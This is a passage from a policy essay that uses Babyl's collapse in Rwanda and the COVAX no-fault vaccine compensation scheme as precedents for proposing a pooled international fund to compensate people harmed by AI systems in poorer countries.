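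Rwanda's contract had more than six years left to run, but the company behind it had run out of money. In an American liquidation, lenders whose loans are secured on the company's property are paid first, and one of them, AlbaCore Capital, was owed more than 300 million dollars. A patient with a claim over bad advice would have ranked far below them and probably received nothing. She might also have had trouble proving the claim. According to the Rwanda Development Board's *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans*, Babyl's platform was expected to build up medical records for much of the population, and it is unclear who holds them now.

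Babyl may have had problems besides money. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* describes the service as halted "for system redesign" and criticises its poor integration with clinics and the difficulty that older and rural patients had in using it. The researchers finished their interviews in January 2023, before the collapse, so their evidence is better at explaining why some people did not use Babyl than why the service closed.

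A plan for the end of funding could have reduced the harm. The usual safeguard is software escrow, in which a neutral third party keeps a copy of the code and releases it if the developer fails. The Gates Foundation's standard grant terms include a related licence, which lets the foundation use technology it has funded to benefit people in poor countries. It is unclear whether Babylon's grant included one. Even with the code, Rwanda would have needed engineers who understood it and money to pay about 650 staff, so a reserve for several months of running costs would probably have been more useful than the software.

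### The COVAX compensation scheme

A reserve held outside the developer's accounts remains available if the developer goes bankrupt, and a shared reserve could protect people in many projects at once. The closest precedent comes from COVAX, a programme led by the World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners that supplied Covid-19 vaccines to 92 low- and middle-income economies during the pandemic. Donors paid for most of the vaccines, and the foreign companies that made them wanted protection from lawsuits before they would supply them.

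WHO's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program* explains that governments had to promise to cover vaccine manufacturers' losses from legal claims, a promise poorer countries could hardly afford. A compensation scheme would reduce the number of lawsuits and therefore the cost of that promise. "No-fault" means that claimants do not have to show that anybody was careless.

The scheme draws on a small levy on each dose, which donors in effect paid because they financed the doses. Insurance provided further cover, which European Pharmaceutical Review put at 150 million dollars.

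**Payment.** The scheme covers death and permanent impairment, and leaves out injuries that heal. It pays a lump sum:

payment = the country's yearly GDP per person × 12 × harm factor

The University of Oxford's *COVAX (WHO) Covid Vaccine NFCS* lists the harm factors. The third column shows the payment in a country with a GDP of 2,000 dollars per person.

| Harm | Factor | Payment |
|---|---|---|
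| Death | 1.0 | $24,000 |
| Impairment of 75 percent or more | 1.5 | $36,000 |
| 50 to 75 percent | 1.0 | $24,000 |
| 25 to 50 percent | 0.5 | $12,000 |
| 10 to 25 percent | 0.25 | $6,000 |
| Below 10 percent | 0.1 | $2,400 |

Claimants in every country also get 100 dollars for each day in hospital, up to 60 days. In a country with a GDP of 500 dollars per person, a 60-day stay therefore brings the same payment as a death. The formula makes the scheme cheap to run and predictable, but it pays only a fraction as much for a death in a poor country as for one in a richer country.

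A claimant needs a registered health professional to state that the vaccine caused the injury. A panel of nurses working for ESIS, a private claims company, then decides whether the vaccine was the most probable cause. Claimants can appeal to a panel that includes doctors. They have to choose between the scheme and a lawsuit, and anyone who accepts the money does so "in full and final settlement of any claims", in the words of Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped to lead COVAX.

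Few people have used the scheme. COVAX delivered 1.75 billion doses, and by 31 May 2024 the scheme had received 172 claims or enquiries, 23 of them about a COVAX vaccine (Gyurko, Uberti and Macleod, *Covid-19 Vaccine No Fault Compensation Schemes*, 2026). That is about one claim or enquiry for every 76 million COVAX doses. The total the scheme has paid does not appear to be public. Applications close on 30 June 2027.

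This is partly because serious injuries from these vaccines are very rare, but many injured people probably never heard of the scheme. A similar scheme for vaccines that the African Union bought had received no applications by February 2024. In Jamaica, which belonged to that scheme, newspapers reported in the same week both that the health minister had said compensation was available and that he had said it was not.

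Gyurko and colleagues contrast this with Estonia, which advertised its scheme, let people apply by pressing a button in the national health portal, and had a strikingly high claim rate. Their research was funded by a drug industry federation, which has an interest in schemes that replace lawsuits, but their criticism that many schemes work poorly goes against that interest.

### A compensation fund for AI

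*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers whether a pooled fund could also work for AI harm that crosses borders, comparing vaccine schemes with the rules for nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage. The features that might carry over include liability without proof of fault, a shared pool of money, and "channelling", which directs all claims to one party. Nuclear treaties, for example, make the plant's operator liable whoever caused the accident. With channelling, the family in the triage case would not have to work out whether the company, the clinic or the maker of the underlying model made the mistake.

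Tran deliberately proposes no institution, because rivalry between states over AI makes a binding agreement unlikely. A working fund would still need to settle what proof it requires, where its money comes from and who controls it.

COVAX's test for compensation is whether the vaccine was the most probable cause of the injury. Suppose a fund applies this test after the assistant wrongly sends home 20 children who then die, and nobody can tell which of them prompt treatment would have saved. If it would have saved 12, each family can show a 60 percent chance that the advice caused the death, so the fund pays all 20. If it would have saved only 8, each family's chance is 40 percent and the fund pays nobody, although the advice caused 8 deaths.

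Taiwan's vaccine injury compensation scheme avoids this all-or-nothing result by classifying claims as associated with the vaccine, unassociated or indeterminate, and paying a lower amount for the indeterminate ones. An AI fund could go further and pay each of the 20 families 40 percent of the full amount, which would cost the same as paying 8 families in full.

The fund could instead list injuries that it will presume the system caused. *The Ebola Vaccine, Iatrogenic Injuries, and Legal Liability* (Attaran and Wilson, 2015), which proposes an international fund for emergency vaccines, describes such a list in the American scheme for childhood vaccines. For the triage assistant, the list might include any death within three days of advice to go home, if the child had a symptom that national guidelines treat as a danger sign. A new AI system, like a new vaccine, has no established injuries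 to list, but doctors could write this list from existing medical guidelines before the assistant is first used.

The fund would need the log of what the assistant advised. A vaccinated person usually has a card recording the dose, but a mother in Kano has no proof that software was involved. If the company has lost the log, the fund should presume that the advice was wrong, because otherwise a company could gain by keeping poor records.

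Wrong refusals of benefits are easier to prove, since an official can often run the formula again with the correct data. But a fund is a poor way to compensate for them, because the government already owes the arrears. If a fund paid the arrears, ministries would have less reason to correct their systems.

A levy on each use of the system could fund compensation, as the levy on each dose does. If compensation is 24,000 dollars per death, a levy of 60 cents per consultation would cover five deaths a year among 200,000 consultations.

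Pooling reduces the reserve each project needs because bad luck in one project rarely coincides with bad luck in another. If a project averages five deaths a year, chance alone will produce more than ten in about 1 year in 70. To keep the risk of running out that low, a single project needs 240,000 dollars, enough to compensate for ten deaths. Twenty such projects together average 100 deaths a year, and the total will exceed 125 in fewer than 1 year in 100. A shared reserve for 125 deaths would be 3 million dollars, or 150,000 per project, and would be less likely to run out than a separate reserve.

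This calculation assumes that the projects fail independently. If all twenty rent the same underlying model, one bad update could raise the number of deaths in all of them at once, and the fund would run out when people needed it. The fund would therefore need insurance for claims above a certain level, as COVAX had, and could limit how many of its projects rely on one supplier. It should also charge developers with worse records more, because under a flat levy careless and careful companies pay the same.

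Collecting the levy would be difficult. COVAX could add it to every dose because it handled all of them, but no single organization supplies all the AI systems used in poorer countries. A company that downloads a free model and builds a medical chatbot from it might never hear of the fund. Tran also asks why public money should underwrite private technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly benefit everybody. That objection is strong for a commercial chatbot but weaker for a triage tool that a charity provides in clinics without a doctor. A few large foundations and development banks could start a fund for the projects they finance without needing a treaty.

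In the 2009 flu pandemic, manufacturers relied on the UN system's legal immunity instead of a compensation scheme. Vaccines for poorer countries passed through the WHO, so that its immunity covered them and it had to settle any claims. COVAX did not use this arrangement. Attaran and Wilson had argued that nobody would trust it again after UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti and the UN used its immunity to defeat the victims' lawsuit.

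An AI fund would face similar distrust if developers chose the people who judge claims. Its panel would need doctors, engineers who can read system logs, and the right to demand records from any company that pays in. The fund would also need staff who can take claims by phone in Hausa.

Gyurko and colleagues recommend printing information about compensation on the vaccination card. A clinic could similarly give every patient a slip saying that software helped with the advice and explaining how to complain if the patient gets worse. This would cost almost nothing, and the fund could use the resulting claims to see where errors cluster. Most people gain nothing by reporting a side effect or bad advice, but a claim may bring them money.

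Developers who pay into a fund will want protection from lawsuits in return, as the vaccine makers did. A fair fund would let a family see the offer before giving up the right to sue, and would preserve that right if the company had hidden what it knew. The scheme for the African Union's vaccines bars claimants from seeking compensation elsewhere while their application is pending, according to the University of Oxford's *Multi-national Covid-19 Vaccine NFCSs* (2023). Under a similar rule, a family in Nigeria could use up the two years it generally has to sue in California while waiting for a decision. An AI fund could avoid this by requiring companies to agree to pause the time limit while the panel considers a claim.
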